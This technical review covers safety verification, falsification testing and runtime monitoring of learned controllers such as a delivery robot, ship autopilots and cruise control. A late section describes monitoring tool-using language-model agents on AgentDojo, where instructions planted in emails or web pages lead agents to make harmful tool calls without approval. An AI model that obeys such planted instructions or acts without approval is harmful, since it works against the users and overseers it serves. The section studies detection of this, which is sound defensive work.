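Methods that try to prove safety directly can return a counterexample to the proof that is not a counterexample to the system's safety. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training a network to serve as part of a proof and then checking it with a solver. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) does this to check hardware designs against LTL requirements, using the network as evidence. If the solver finds a state in which the proof's conditions fail, that state refutes the proof, but the system may still be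 safe and another attempt at a proof may succeed.

### ReachECO: from a failed proof to a repair

Changing only the last action before a possible violation may not fix it, because the violation may already be unavoidable. In the cruise-control task that Kresse and colleagues use, a car approaching another at 40 metres per second needs a gap of more than 8 metres to slow down in time, even with full braking. They call a state losing if no choice of actions can prevent a later violation.

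Their method, ReachECO, looks for the point where a different action would still have helped. It works with controllers that use one action for each cell of the state space. Kresse and colleagues chose a type of network that they can train in the usual way and then convert exactly into a logic circuit built from small lookup tables. The repair goes through these steps:

1. **Find the failing boxes.** ReachECO propagates boxes of states forward. A box fails if the system might enter the unsafe region before the next decision, or might arrive in a state already known to be losing.
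2. **Look for another action.** For each failing box, it tries other actions that would keep the system safe for one more step.
3. **Go back if necessary.** If no action works, it moves to the box one step earlier and looks for an action that can keep the system safe for two steps, whichever box comes next. If that fails too, it goes back again and looks three steps ahead, and so on. When it can prove that a box is losing, it remembers this for later searches.
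4. **Combine the repairs.** Two failures may call for different actions in the same cell. A solver looks for one action per cell that fixes everything, and prefers actions close to the original ones. If it finds none, ReachECO goes further back.
5. **Patch and check again.** ReachECO changes the affected cells and restarts the analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

ReachECO also removes one source of spurious failures before it goes back. To save time, the forward analysis merges boxes in the same cell into one larger box, which may contain states that were in none of the originals. When a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the previous step without merging. If the failure disappears, it keeps those boxes separate from then on. The boxes can still be too large, because the method also overestimates how the system moves.

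The patch is an extra circuit that recognises the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. It leaves the output in all other cells unchanged, whereas retraining can alter the controller's behaviour in places unrelated to the failure.

Kresse and colleagues prove three guarantees. First, any controller that ReachECO returns is safe in the model for the stated number of steps, or forever if the sets stop growing. Second, the procedure ends if there are finitely many cells, actions and steps and the solver finds a combined repair whenever one exists. Third, if ReachECO tries every possible action, it finds a repair whenever one can be proved safe using its boxes. Trying every action usually takes too long, so in practice the third guarantee covers only the actions it tries. If ReachECO returns "unknown", a safe controller may still exist.

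Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers for cruise control, each of which crashed in 12 to 33 percent of 1,000 sampled runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe forever, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. For gaps of up to 30 metres, this took an average of 163 seconds without recording losing states, 29 seconds when ReachECO learned them along the way, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start.

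For gaps of up to 100 metres, the search had to look at least 11 steps ahead, which was infeasible with the usual 11 actions. It succeeded in 19 seconds when full braking was the only alternative it tried. With the exact losing set, it took 2 seconds and changed the output in about 8 percent of states. A method that retrained the same type of controller on its failures, with the same information, took 25 seconds and changed the output in 97 percent of states. These results come from a simplified task in which the car can brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far more than any ordinary car can manage.

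In Docking2D, a spacecraft must approach a dock without exceeding a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The analysis had to cover more than 850 steps, and ReachECO proved all three controllers safe until docking, taking 15 to 65 minutes for each. One controller needed no changes. Another had been safe in every sampled run but needed changes in five cells before the proof succeeded. The third had been safe in only 76 percent of sampled runs from the initial region, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001 percent of the total.

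The competition's docking benchmark uses the same speed limit and remains unsolved. The success of Kresse and colleagues does not count as a solution because they replaced the benchmark's ordinary network with their own type. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, but the success with a different controller suggests that the choice of network matters too.

In Car2D, a car has to steer around two obstacles to reach a goal. All 1,000 sampled runs of the original controller were safe, but the reachability analysis flagged a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. ReachECO ran 1,358 one-step, 88 two-step and 7 three-step lookahead searches.

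The sampled runs almost never entered some of the repaired regions. The original controller may have had a rare fault that 1,000 samples missed, or the boxes may have contained states the car could never reach. Kresse and colleagues leave both explanations open. The repair doesn't settle the question, because the proof applies only to the new controller. To show that the fault was real, somebody would have to find a starting state from which the original controller drives into an obstacle.

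## Finding violations by simulation

Falsification is the search for a run that violates a requirement, such as one in which the original Car2D controller crashes. It treats the controller as a black box. A program sets up a scenario in a simulator, lets the controller act, and checks only the resulting run. Falsification needs neither a table of states nor bounds on the network's outputs, so it can test policies far too large for reachability analysis.

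*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario by its fixed parameters, such as starting positions, and its inputs over time, such as the movements of other ships. Falsification looks for any scenario in which the system violates its requirement. Finding the most likely such scenario and estimating how often violations happen are separate tasks.

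### Scoring a run

A search needs more than a yes-or-no verdict, because nearly every run of a well-trained controller passes. Signal temporal logic (STL) provides a number. Its propositions compare a measured quantity with a threshold, as in distance > 0.5. Each run gets a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The score follows from these rules:

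| Formula | Score at a given step |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| ¬φ | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| G φ | the smallest score of φ from this step on |
| F φ | the largest score of φ from this step on |
| φ U ψ | for each step k from here on, the smaller of ψ's score at k and φ's lowest score before k; then the largest of these |

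If an operator has a time limit, only the steps within the limit count.

Suppose the delivery robot must always stay more than 0.5 metres from people, so the formula is G(distance > 0.5). Here are two runs of four steps:

| Run | Distances (m) | Distance − 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 | 1.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | 2.0, 1.2, 0.7, 0.4 | 1.5, 0.7, 0.2, −0.1 | −0.1 |

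Run B violates the requirement by 10 centimetres. Run A passes, but its score shows that it came within 10 centimetres of a violation. A run in which the robot never came closer than 1.5 metres would score +1.0. An optimiser minimising the score will therefore try new scenarios near run A first.

Scores are less helpful when a formula mixes different quantities. Let "near" mean a distance below 2 metres and "slow" a speed below 0.3 metres per second. The slowing rule's score at each step is the larger of two numbers: the distance minus 2, and 0.3 minus the speed at the next step. If the person is 1.9 metres away and the robot then moves at 1 metre per second, the two numbers are −0.1 and −0.7, so the score is −0.1. At 2 metres per second the score is still −0.1, so it gives the optimiser no information that the violation got worse.

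*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by converting every quantity into time, for example by dividing distances by the ship's top speed. It also scores the two halves of an "if … then" rule separately. A run can pass because the rule never applied, so the search first looks for a scenario in which the "if" part is true, and only then for one in which the "then" part fails.

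### One search, step by step

A search for a violation by the delivery robot could go like this:

1. **Choose what to vary.** The engineer sets ranges for the person's starting position, walking speed and the moment they step into the corridor. A disturbance that changes continuously has to be reduced to a few numbers first. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes one common way, which is to choose values at evenly spaced times and join them with straight lines.
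2. **Simulate.** The program picks a scenario at random, runs the trained policy in it and records the distances. Suppose it gets run A.
3. **Score the run.** The score is +0.1.
4. **Change the scenario slightly.** The person now steps out half a second earlier, and the program simulates again.
5. **Decide where to continue.** If the new score is lower, the search continues from the new scenario. If it is higher, a method called simulated annealing sometimes continues from there anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.
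6. **Stop at the first negative score, or when the budget runs out.** If the new run is run B, the program saves the scenario and the run, along with any random seed needed to repeat them.

Simulated annealing accepts some worse scenarios so that the search is less likely to get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change raises the score even though a violation exists elsewhere. The search can still get stuck, and *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats 300 iterations without a new lowest score as a sign that it has.

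Run B is a bad prefix, which a reader can check by looking at the last distance. In longer tests, a runtime monitor can serve as the test oracle, the program that decides whether a run passed.

### Different ways to choose scenarios

S-TaLiRo and Breach are general toolboxes that compute robustness scores for a simulated system, and engineers use them with many different optimisers. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes several newer tools built on them for the falsification category of the yearly verification competition. One of these, ForeSee, builds on Breach. It first picks one part of the formula to target, which avoids comparing metres with metres per second. It then lowers that part's score with CMA-ES, an algorithm that samples scenarios and shifts later samples towards the best ones.

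Optimisers can waste simulations on behaviour that a proof could rule out. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) combines proof with optimisation. One example is an engine controller whose code has four branches, which gives about a million possible branch sequences over ten steps. RampoNN groups these sequences and bounds the robustness score of each group. It discards any group whose lower bound is above zero, and S-TaLiRo searches the rest. On its own, S-TaLiRo reached the three-hour limit without finding the violations that took many steps to develop.

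RampoNN's experiments used control code written by people, so they don't show how well it would work on a learned controller. Its neural networks represent the physical system and the formula. The experiments show why engineers should search again after each repair. RampoNN found a violation in the first version of the engine controller in 40 seconds. The repaired version had a different fault, which it found in about a minute. It found none in the third version after 17 minutes. This result proves that the model has no violations in the groups RampoNN discarded. In the groups it passed to S-TaLiRo, the search found no violations but didn't prove there are none.

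Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures by choosing disturbances during the run. It usually trains a second policy, an adversary, which observes the simulation and decides what the surroundings do at each step. With the probabilities from the previous section, for example, it should prefer s0 s1 s2 s2, which has probability 0.05, to the longer violation, which has probability 0.04. An ordinary falsifier could return either, or a scenario too unlikely to justify repairing the controller.

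Sitorus and colleagues train an adversary to steer several ships towards a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. Their simulator combines sealed components from different suppliers, so the adversary can't observe the full state. They therefore give it a memory of earlier observations and penalise abrupt changes of course to keep the other ships' movements realistic.

Müller and colleagues object that training such an adversary is tedious and that testers must repeat it for every system. Sitorus and colleagues found that their adversary worked in different types of encounter and could also be made to work against another version of the collision-avoidance system. If this holds more widely, the effort of training matters less for a team that tests many versions of a controller.

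Both approaches assume there is a way to measure whether the search is getting closer to a failure. Many tests of reinforcement-learning policies use the policy's reward for this, but Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that a well-trained policy earns high rewards almost everywhere. In Cart Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, every successful run earns the same reward.

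Their method, Prior Random Testing, uses no reward. It varies only the starting conditions, tries the hardest ones early, and otherwise spreads its tests as evenly as it can. Suppose a starting condition ranges from 0 to 1 and the program has tested 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test is at 1, which is 0.3 away from the nearest earlier test, and the one after that is at 0.5.

A person has to say which conditions are hard, such as a high initial speed for a lunar lander. This judgement can be wrong, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy succeeded at a difficult task but failed at an easier one. They guard against such errors by spreading the tests evenly. Their method took less than half the testing effort of random testing.

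### Searches against learned controllers

Müller and colleagues trained a neural network to steer a ship past one other ship in open water. If a risk of collision lasts for a minute and the network's ship has to give way, that ship must turn by at least 20 degrees within 75 seconds and remove the risk within 150. Each search for a violation varied the other ship's steering and acceleration and could use up to 320 evaluations. The other ship had to obey its own traffic rules, so that it couldn't force a violation by breaking them.

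They trained one set of policies on random scenarios and three others on scenarios from these searches, each with a different optimiser. They then tested all of them on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 scenarios from the searches. The last column gives the lowest average among the three groups:

| Result | Standard training | Training with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the rules, random scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3% |
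| Same, counting only runs where a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Obeyed the rules, scenarios from searches | 57.6% | 86.7% |
| Same, counting only runs where a rule applied | 35.9% | 71.7% |
| Reached the destination, random scenarios | 75.1% | 44.3% |

Ships controlled by policies with standard training broke the rules in 4.3 percent of random scenarios and 42.4 percent of scenarios found by search. These policies looked safe in random testing partly because no give-way rule applied in 79 percent of the runs. The searches had targeted policies being trained with falsification, so a search aimed at the standard policies might have found even more violations. Training with falsification improved compliance, but the ships reached their destination much less often.

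The 2026 competition included a neural network that controls the position of a levitating magnet. When the target position changes, the magnet must settle close to the new target within two seconds and stay there for one second. Each tool had ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations, and the organisers ran a purely random search as a baseline. The table shows results for the standard tolerance and for a looser one, which is harder to violate. The averages include only successful trials.

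| Search | Standard tolerance: violations found | Average simulations | Looser tolerance: violations found | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 of 10 trials | 38.6 | 0 of 10 trials | – |
| ForeSee | 10 of 10 trials | 72.9 | 9 of 10 trials | 326.1 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 of 10 trials | 366.9 | 0 of 10 trials | – |

Random search found violations fastest when they were common but found none when they were rare. ForeSee nearly always found the rare ones. Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, was at a disadvantage because the method it used shared one budget among all the requirements for a model.

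One new entrant, GLLMPro, uses the language model GPT-5 to generate scenarios from the requirement and the scores of earlier runs. It competed on a version of the task in which the target position has exactly three constant segments. With the looser tolerance, it found a violation in all ten trials, after 170.1 simulations on average. ForeSee succeeded in five trials and random search in four. No tool found a violation by the competition's other neural controller, which regulates pressure in a steam condenser.

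Some evaluations compute robustness scores without searching for failures. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) had a regulator score 100 runs of a policy and recommend improvements to its designers. They trained a small wheeled robot to reach a goal among obstacles. One rule required the robot to return to gentle turning within 50 steps of starting a sharp turn, and to keep to it for at least five steps. The robot broke this rule in 91 of 100 simulated runs, and in 64 after the designers changed the reward and trained it further.

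They also trained a policy for the racing game Mario Kart. Retraining raised the share of runs in which the car obeyed the rule about returning to the track from 8 to 99 percent, but the remaining failure scored −19, as bad as the worst one before retraining. The evaluation used only 100 runs and didn't search for rare failures, so it can't show how many others like it exist.

### From the simulator to the real system

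A violation found by falsification is a real run of the simulator, so merged states can't have made it spurious. But the simulator may model friction, sensor delays or pedestrians incorrectly, so an engineer has to replay the scenario on the target system, for example with a padded dummy on a motorised cart in place of the pedestrian.

The score helps to judge whether the violation will recur in the replay. In run B, the distance fell to 0.4 metres, which is 0.1 metres below the limit. If every distance in the real run differs from the simulated one by less than 0.1 metres, the real robot violates the requirement too. A simulator that is accurate only to 0.2 metres can't support this conclusion. The error also has to stay small over the whole run, because a slightly different observation can make the policy choose a different action.

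Even replaying a run on another computer can fail. The competition's organisers check submitted inputs by rerunning them. In one benchmark, the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. Two tools found inputs just under this limit, but exporting them to a file rounded them to exactly 61.2, so the checking program rejected them. The organisers also couldn't confirm some runs from a tool that samples signals at intervals and ignores what happens in between.

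The differences are larger on a physical robot. Sakano and colleagues tested their wheeled robot in a smaller area and at half speed, and it turned more often than in simulation. The retrained policy still took a smoother path than the original. Their abstract reports a 27 percent improvement in smooth navigation for the real-world test, but this figure matches the gain in simulation, where compliance rose from 9 to 36 percent. The evidence from the real robot is much weaker because it consists of example paths.

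A violation reproduced in replay may still not be caused by a flaw in the controller. Müller and colleagues used only one other ship because several ships can easily create a situation in which any action breaks some rule. A counterexample from such a situation shows a problem with the rules, which retraining the controller can't fix.

### When no run fails

Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 scenarios, drawn independently from the same distribution, and the robot passes every time. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000. This probability equals 0.05 when p is about 0.003, so the engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3 percent. For any large number of runs n, the bound is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million safe runs.

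Under this bound, a fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day could still have a failure rate of 0.3 percent and break the rule 30 times a day. The 1,000 safe Car2D runs, if independent, are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent.

The bound also holds only for the scenario distribution, simulator, policy and run length used in the test. The distribution matters, since the failure rate in the ship experiment was ten times higher in scenarios from searches than in random ones. If a rule applied in only 210 of 1,000 safe runs, the bound on its failure rate in situations where it applies is about 1.4 percent.

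A guided search that finds no violation gives no such bound. Each scenario depends on earlier scores, so the runs are neither independent nor typical of normal operation. A thousand runs around one local minimum may leave most of the scenarios untested. Manganaris and colleagues describe falsification as good at finding bugs but unable to give guarantees. A failed search is more convincing if the same tool, with the same budget, has found faults that engineers planted in similar controllers, but that is evidence about the tool and can't be converted into a failure rate.

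With the looser tolerance on the magnet controller, ten trials of random search used 15,000 simulations and found no violation. If the runs were independent, the failure rate for inputs drawn this way is at most about 0.02 percent. ForeSee still found violations in nine of its ten trials. A failure can be very rare under random sampling and still be easy for an optimiser to find. Entrants could also choose the shape of their input signals, so ForeSee may have tried inputs that the random search could never have drawn.

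Some tools try to combine guided search with statistical bounds. Part-X, a component of Ψ-TaLiRo, divides the space of scenarios into regions and uses a statistical model of the score to estimate what fraction of the space leads to violations. In a benchmark with five cars that must keep their distance from one another, it reported a 95 percent upper bound of zero for this fraction, although it had found a violation in nine of its ten trials. The violating region may have been too small for the statistical model to detect, so an upper bound of zero from such a tool doesn't prove that no violation exists.

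## Monitoring a controller while it runs

A robot that passed every simulated test can still meet situations in the corridor that no tester thought of. Runtime verification checks the robot's real runs using a program called a monitor, which reads the trace step by step and raises an alarm once the run has violated the requirement.

A model checker needs a description of the system because it has to establish that all runs satisfy a formula, whereas a monitor checks only the current run. Bauer and colleagues point out that monitoring is usually a far easier computation and works even on a system whose inner workings nobody can describe. The monitor reads only the labels of the states the system passes through, so the controller can be a network of any size. The drawback is that the verdict covers only the run that was checked.

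The same monitor can run online, while the robot is driving, or offline, on a log. Online, the amount of computation per step matters more than the amount needed to build the monitor, because engineers build it once but it shares the robot's computer all day.

### Three verdicts

A monitor has only ever read a finite part of an infinite trace. Bauer and colleagues therefore defined LTL3, which has the same formulas as LTL but three verdicts. For a finite trace u and a formula φ, the verdict is:

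- true, if uσ satisfies φ for every infinite trace σ
- false, if uσ violates φ for every infinite trace σ
- inconclusive, otherwise

The verdict is false exactly when u is a bad prefix. The monitor also needs an inconclusive verdict, because true and false alone would be misleading. Suppose the delivery robot starts in the corridor and the requirement is slow U dock. While the robot moves slowly towards its dock, it has neither met nor broken the requirement, so the verdict is inconclusive. The verdict becomes false if the robot speeds up before reaching the dock, and true if it reaches the dock first. Neither verdict can change afterwards, so the monitor can stop. For some formulas, such as G F dock, the verdict stays inconclusive forever.

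### Building the monitor

Bauer and colleagues show how to turn any LTL formula into a finite-state machine in which each state has one of these verdicts. For the slowing rule, G(near → X slow), the construction works as follows.

1. Build an automaton for the rule and another for its negation. The automaton for the rule can have the three states that the model checker used: "clear", "alert" and "broken". It accepts an infinite trace if it never reaches "broken". The automaton for the negation starts in "waiting", where it can stay whatever happens. When a person is near, it can also guess that a violation is starting and move to "suspect". If the robot is not slow at the next step, it moves on to "proved" and stays there, and otherwise that path ends. It accepts if some path reaches "proved".
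2. Test each state for emptiness, which means finding out whether the automaton could accept any infinite trace at all from there. Only "broken" fails.
3. Treat both machines as automata for finite traces, in which every state that passed the test is an accepting state. If the automaton for the rule rejects a finite trace, no continuation can satisfy the rule, so the verdict is false. If the automaton for the negation rejects it, no continuation can violate the rule, so the verdict is true.
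4. Determinise both automata, so that each trace leads to exactly one state. The automaton for the rule already has this property. The other one gets a new state for each set of old states it could be in, and there are four such sets: "waiting" alone, "waiting" with "suspect", "waiting" with "proved", and all three.
5. Run the two automata side by side. Of the twelve possible pairs, a trace can reach only four. The pairs with "clear" and "alert" have the verdict inconclusive, and the two pairs with "broken" have the verdict false.
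6. Minimise the result by merging states that no future input can tell apart. The two "broken" pairs merge, which leaves three states.

The verdict is never true, because "waiting" belongs to all four sets and is an accepting state. This is as it should be, since a robot that has always obeyed the rule could break it at the next encounter. On the run s0 s1 s2 s2, the finished monitor does this:

| Step | True propositions | Monitor state | Verdict |
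|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock, slow | clear | inconclusive |
| 1 | none | clear | inconclusive |
| 2 | near | alert | inconclusive |
| 3 | near | broken | false |

The monitor raises the alarm at the last step of the minimal bad prefix, and no correct monitor could raise it sooner without more information about the robot.

Like a tight automaton, the monitor can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because the first step and the determinisation can each increase its size exponentially. The implementation by Bauer and colleagues avoids the second increase by determinising during the run. It keeps the set of states the automaton could currently be in, and computes the next set only when the next observation arrives.

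### Progression: a tableau step for each observation

A monitor can also work without automata by rewriting the formula itself. This method, formula progression, takes the formula and one observed set of propositions and returns the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. It uses the tableau rules from earlier, except that the observation supplies the values of the propositions, so the monitor doesn't have to try them out as a tableau does.

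| Formula | What remains after one observed step |
|---|---|
| p | true if p is in the observed set, otherwise false |
| X α | α |
| G α | what remains of α, and also G α |
| F α | either what remains of α, or F α |
| α U β | either what remains of β, or both what remains of α and α U β |

"Not", "and" and "or" stay in place while progression rewrites the parts they connect. With R standing for the slowing rule, the robot's run gives:

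| Step | True propositions | Remaining formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock, slow | R | inconclusive |
| 1 | none | R | inconclusive |
| 2 | near | slow ∧ R | inconclusive |
| 3 | near | false | false |

At step 2, near is true, so X slow requires slow to hold at step 3. At step 3 the robot is not slow, so the whole formula becomes false. The three formulas that progression leaves correspond to the monitor states "clear", "alert" and "broken". Progression therefore builds only the part of the same machine that this run visits.

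The table omits a step. The rules turn R at step 0 into true ∧ R, which the monitor's code must then simplify to R. Andreas Bauer and Yliès Falcone stated in 2016, without proof, that progression gives the same verdicts as LTL3. Amjad and colleagues proved this in the 2026 paper discussed earlier. Their theorem is that when a finite trace t turns φ into φ′, the LTL3 verdict on t is true if and only if φ′ holds for every trace, and false if and only if φ′ holds for none. They first show that a single rewriting step preserves the verdicts in both directions, then extend this to whole traces by induction on their length.

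If the simplifier fails to recognise such a φ′, the monitor can raise an alarm late or not at all, but the simplifier cannot cause a false alarm as long as each of its simplifications is correct.

### Which method is faster?

*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, from September 2026, compared the two methods on runs that end. Such runs need four verdicts instead of three, because the formula would be either satisfied or violated if the trace stopped now, and a continuation may or may not be able to reverse that result. At each step, the progression monitor rewrites the formula twice, once as if the trace ended there and once as if it continued. It then uses the BLACK solver to check whether a continuation could reverse the verdict.

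One benchmark set had 3,637 formula-trace pairs. The formulas were large conjunctions of rules that a program extracted from the event logs of real business processes. Each monitor had three minutes per pair.

| Monitor | Pairs completed | Average time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton, built with Lydia | 2,621 | 0.80 s | 0.09 s |
| Automaton, built with Spot | 2,621 | 2.11 s | 0.01 s |
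| Progression | 3,535 | 2.71 s | 0.19 s |
| Progression and Spot together | 3,577 | 4.42 s | 0.11 s |

The times cover only completed pairs, so a method that finishes more of the hard cases gets a worse average. The combined monitor starts with progression while a second thread builds the automaton, then switches to the automaton when it is ready.

The other set had 4,471 pairs, with formulas from a 2025 competition and traces of 500 steps. Over both sets, progression completed 18 percent more pairs than the automata, and the combination about 30 percent more. Where both methods finished, the automaton was about twice as fast. Its failures almost always occurred during construction, before it had read any of the trace. Progression did better on nearly all formulas with more than about 1,000 symbols.

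When the formulas included arithmetic conditions, such as x′ > x for "x increases", progression solved 32 of 36 cases and the automata solved 19. Progression was also faster in every case that both solved.

The experiments measured time but not memory, for which there are only theoretical bounds. The bound for automata is the doubly exponential one above. A remaining formula can double in size at every step, though the researchers found this rare in practice. Formulas also recur, so the monitor can reuse the solver's earlier answers. On the 500-step traces, it needed only 61 solver calls on average.

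The automaton is the obvious choice for the delivery robot because the slowing rule is short, the machine has three states, and each step is one table lookup that always takes the same time. The time for a solver call can vary, which matters if the robot has a tenth of a second to brake. Progression suits long lists of rules, especially if they change often. It can also keep the rules separate and show which one failed, which is hard with a single large automaton.

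### Monitors on language-model agents

Some of the most detailed recent evidence on learned systems comes from language-model agents, which act by calling tools, for example to send an email or pay a bill. The record of these calls is a trace.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through temporal-logic monitors without running any agent. They used a logic that extends temporal logic with data and time limits, so a rule can refer to a particular payee or to the last 24 hours. Each of their five general rules requires approval before a risky action. The risky actions are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing device settings.

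Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which somebody has planted instructions in the emails or web pages that the agent reads. For the model GPT-4o, the results were:

| Recorded runs | Alarms |
|---|---|
| 1,931 successful attacks | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| – before the final harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) |
| – only at that call | 342 (17.7%) |
| 123 runs without an attack | 36 (29.3%) |

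Early alarms typically came one tool call before the harmful one. An alarm at the harmful call itself can stop it only if the monitor checks the call before the tool runs it.

The rules raise an alarm in nearly a third of harmless runs, which is far too many for a system that blocks actions, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend them only for picking out runs for human review. The alarms are so frequent because none of the 6,899 recorded GPT-4o runs contains an approval. The user in AgentDojo gives only one instruction, at the start, so the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. These alarms are correct under the rule, since the trace is a bad prefix, but they show only that the agent acted without a recorded approval, which is not evidence of an attack. For the same reason, some of the early alarms may concern a different action from the one that did the harm.

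Approvals are more common in some other agent logs. In τ-bench, another benchmark, the user and the agent have a conversation, and 1,039 of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything.

More specific rules raised fewer false alarms. In the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that allows a transfer only if the payee has already appeared in the account data. False alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but the share of successful attacks detected also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. In 700 harmless banking runs pooled from recordings of many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

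Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, used progression to monitor agents in three text-based environments: planning truck deliveries, cooking a meal and doing science experiments. A typical rule was that one package must arrive before another. The agents were told to obey the rules but sometimes broke them. A language model labelled each step, and progression did the temporal reasoning.

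They compared this with language models that read the whole log and judged it directly. Small models that only supplied labels matched or beat much larger models acting as judges on F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms in one number. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their results, so their difficulty lay in the temporal reasoning. In a separate test, smaller models began to miss the pattern "A, and later B" once the two events were about ten steps apart.

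The comparison somewhat favours the monitor. The researchers obtained the correct answers by running the same monitor on perfect labels, so only labelling errors could lower its score. A mistake in translating a rule into LTL would not have shown up. The judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### When labels are missing or wrong

Kekatos and colleagues ran four different monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, on another set of 483 attacks and got identical results from all four. The labels were much less dependable. A program assigned each tool to a type of action by looking for keywords in its name, and its labels fully matched a human labeller's for 47 of 54 tools. One keyword for approvals, "ack", also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After the team corrected this and a similar error, the share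 of successful attacks detected rose from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the monitor's verdicts are correct provided that the labels are correct. If a camera misses the person at step 2, the robot's monitor stays in the "clear" state and never raises the alarm. If the camera mistakes a coat stand for a person, a robot driving normally sets off a false alarm. Since a verdict of false is final, a single wrong label would make the monitor useless for the rest of the day. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also use a version that resets after each violation.

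A label can also be right but late. Suppose the robot makes the run s0 s1 s2 s3 s0 s1, in which it brakes for a person as it should, and the camera's label arrives one step after the speed reading:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 | s0 | s1 |
| near, in reality | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| near, one step late | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
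| slow | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The robot is actually slow after every step at which someone is near. But in the delayed trace, someone is near at step 4 and the robot is fast at step 5, so the monitor reports a violation that never happened.

If a label is missing, the monitor has to consider every value the label could have had. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a monitor that reports false only if the requirement fails on every run of a system model that fits the observations. If the person detector drops out at step 2 of the earlier violating run s0 s1 s2 s2, a monitor without a model could be in "clear" or "alert" after that step and in "alert" or "broken" after step 3, so the verdict remains inconclusive. With the robot's table of moves, the monitor can infer the missing label. From s1 the robot goes either to its dock or to s2, and it was not at its dock,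 so somebody was near. The verdict is then false at step 3, but it depends on the table being correct.

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to estimate robustness scores from camera images and used separate calibration data to bound the estimation error. In a test at a pedestrian crossing, a monitor that estimated only the current values and stored earlier ones gave tighter bounds for rules about short periods. For long periods, a monitor that directly estimated the score of each temporal part of the formula gave bounds up to four times tighter. With such a bound, a monitor can report how much safety margin remains after allowing for estimation error, which a plain label would not show.

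*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a lower alarm threshold tends to produce more false alarms and a higher one more missed failures. It adds that old observations and slow monitors delay detection, so an evaluation should also report how much warning time an alarm gives.

### What to log

An alarm becomes evidence when somebody who was not there can check it. For the delivery robot, the log should contain:

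| Entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data and the robot's state | recompute the labels, and see whether the coat stand was a person |
| Labels, and the version of the program that produced them | check the verdict by hand |
| The exact formula and its version | confirm which rule was in force |
| Controller version, internal memory and random seed | replay the decision on the same network |
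| A time stamp for each reading | detect delayed labels and missing steps |

The formula's version matters because engineers revise rules. If somebody removes the X from the slowing rule, a log that satisfied the old version can violate the new one. The controller's version matters because retraining can remove the fault or move it elsewhere.

Time stamps are essential for rules with deadlines. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that lets an agent export data only within 24 hours of the owner's consent, using logs they had written themselves. The rule allows an export 12 hours after consent but not 48 hours after. The benchmark recordings they examined contain no time stamps, so nobody could apply such a rule to them. They propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the object and recipient of the action, an approval number, and the state before and after.

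Whenever the remaining formula changes, the monitor of Alamdari and colleagues records the step number, the agent's input and output, the labels and the new remaining formula. For the robot's violation, this record has two entries. At step 2 somebody is near and the remaining formula becomes slow ∧ R, and at step 3 the robot is not slow and the remaining formula becomes false. A reader can check these entries in seconds, but still needs the full log to check that nothing relevant happened in between and that the labels were right. Neither this record nor the twelve fields include the versions of the formula and the controller, so an engineer would have to add them.

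### Acting on an alarm

When the monitor outputs false at step 3, the robot is already driving fast beside a person. Bauer and colleagues stress that runtime verification only detects violations and does not change the system's behaviour. How to respond to a violation is a separate design decision. Manganaris and colleagues describe the simplest response for robots, halting the policy and calling a person.

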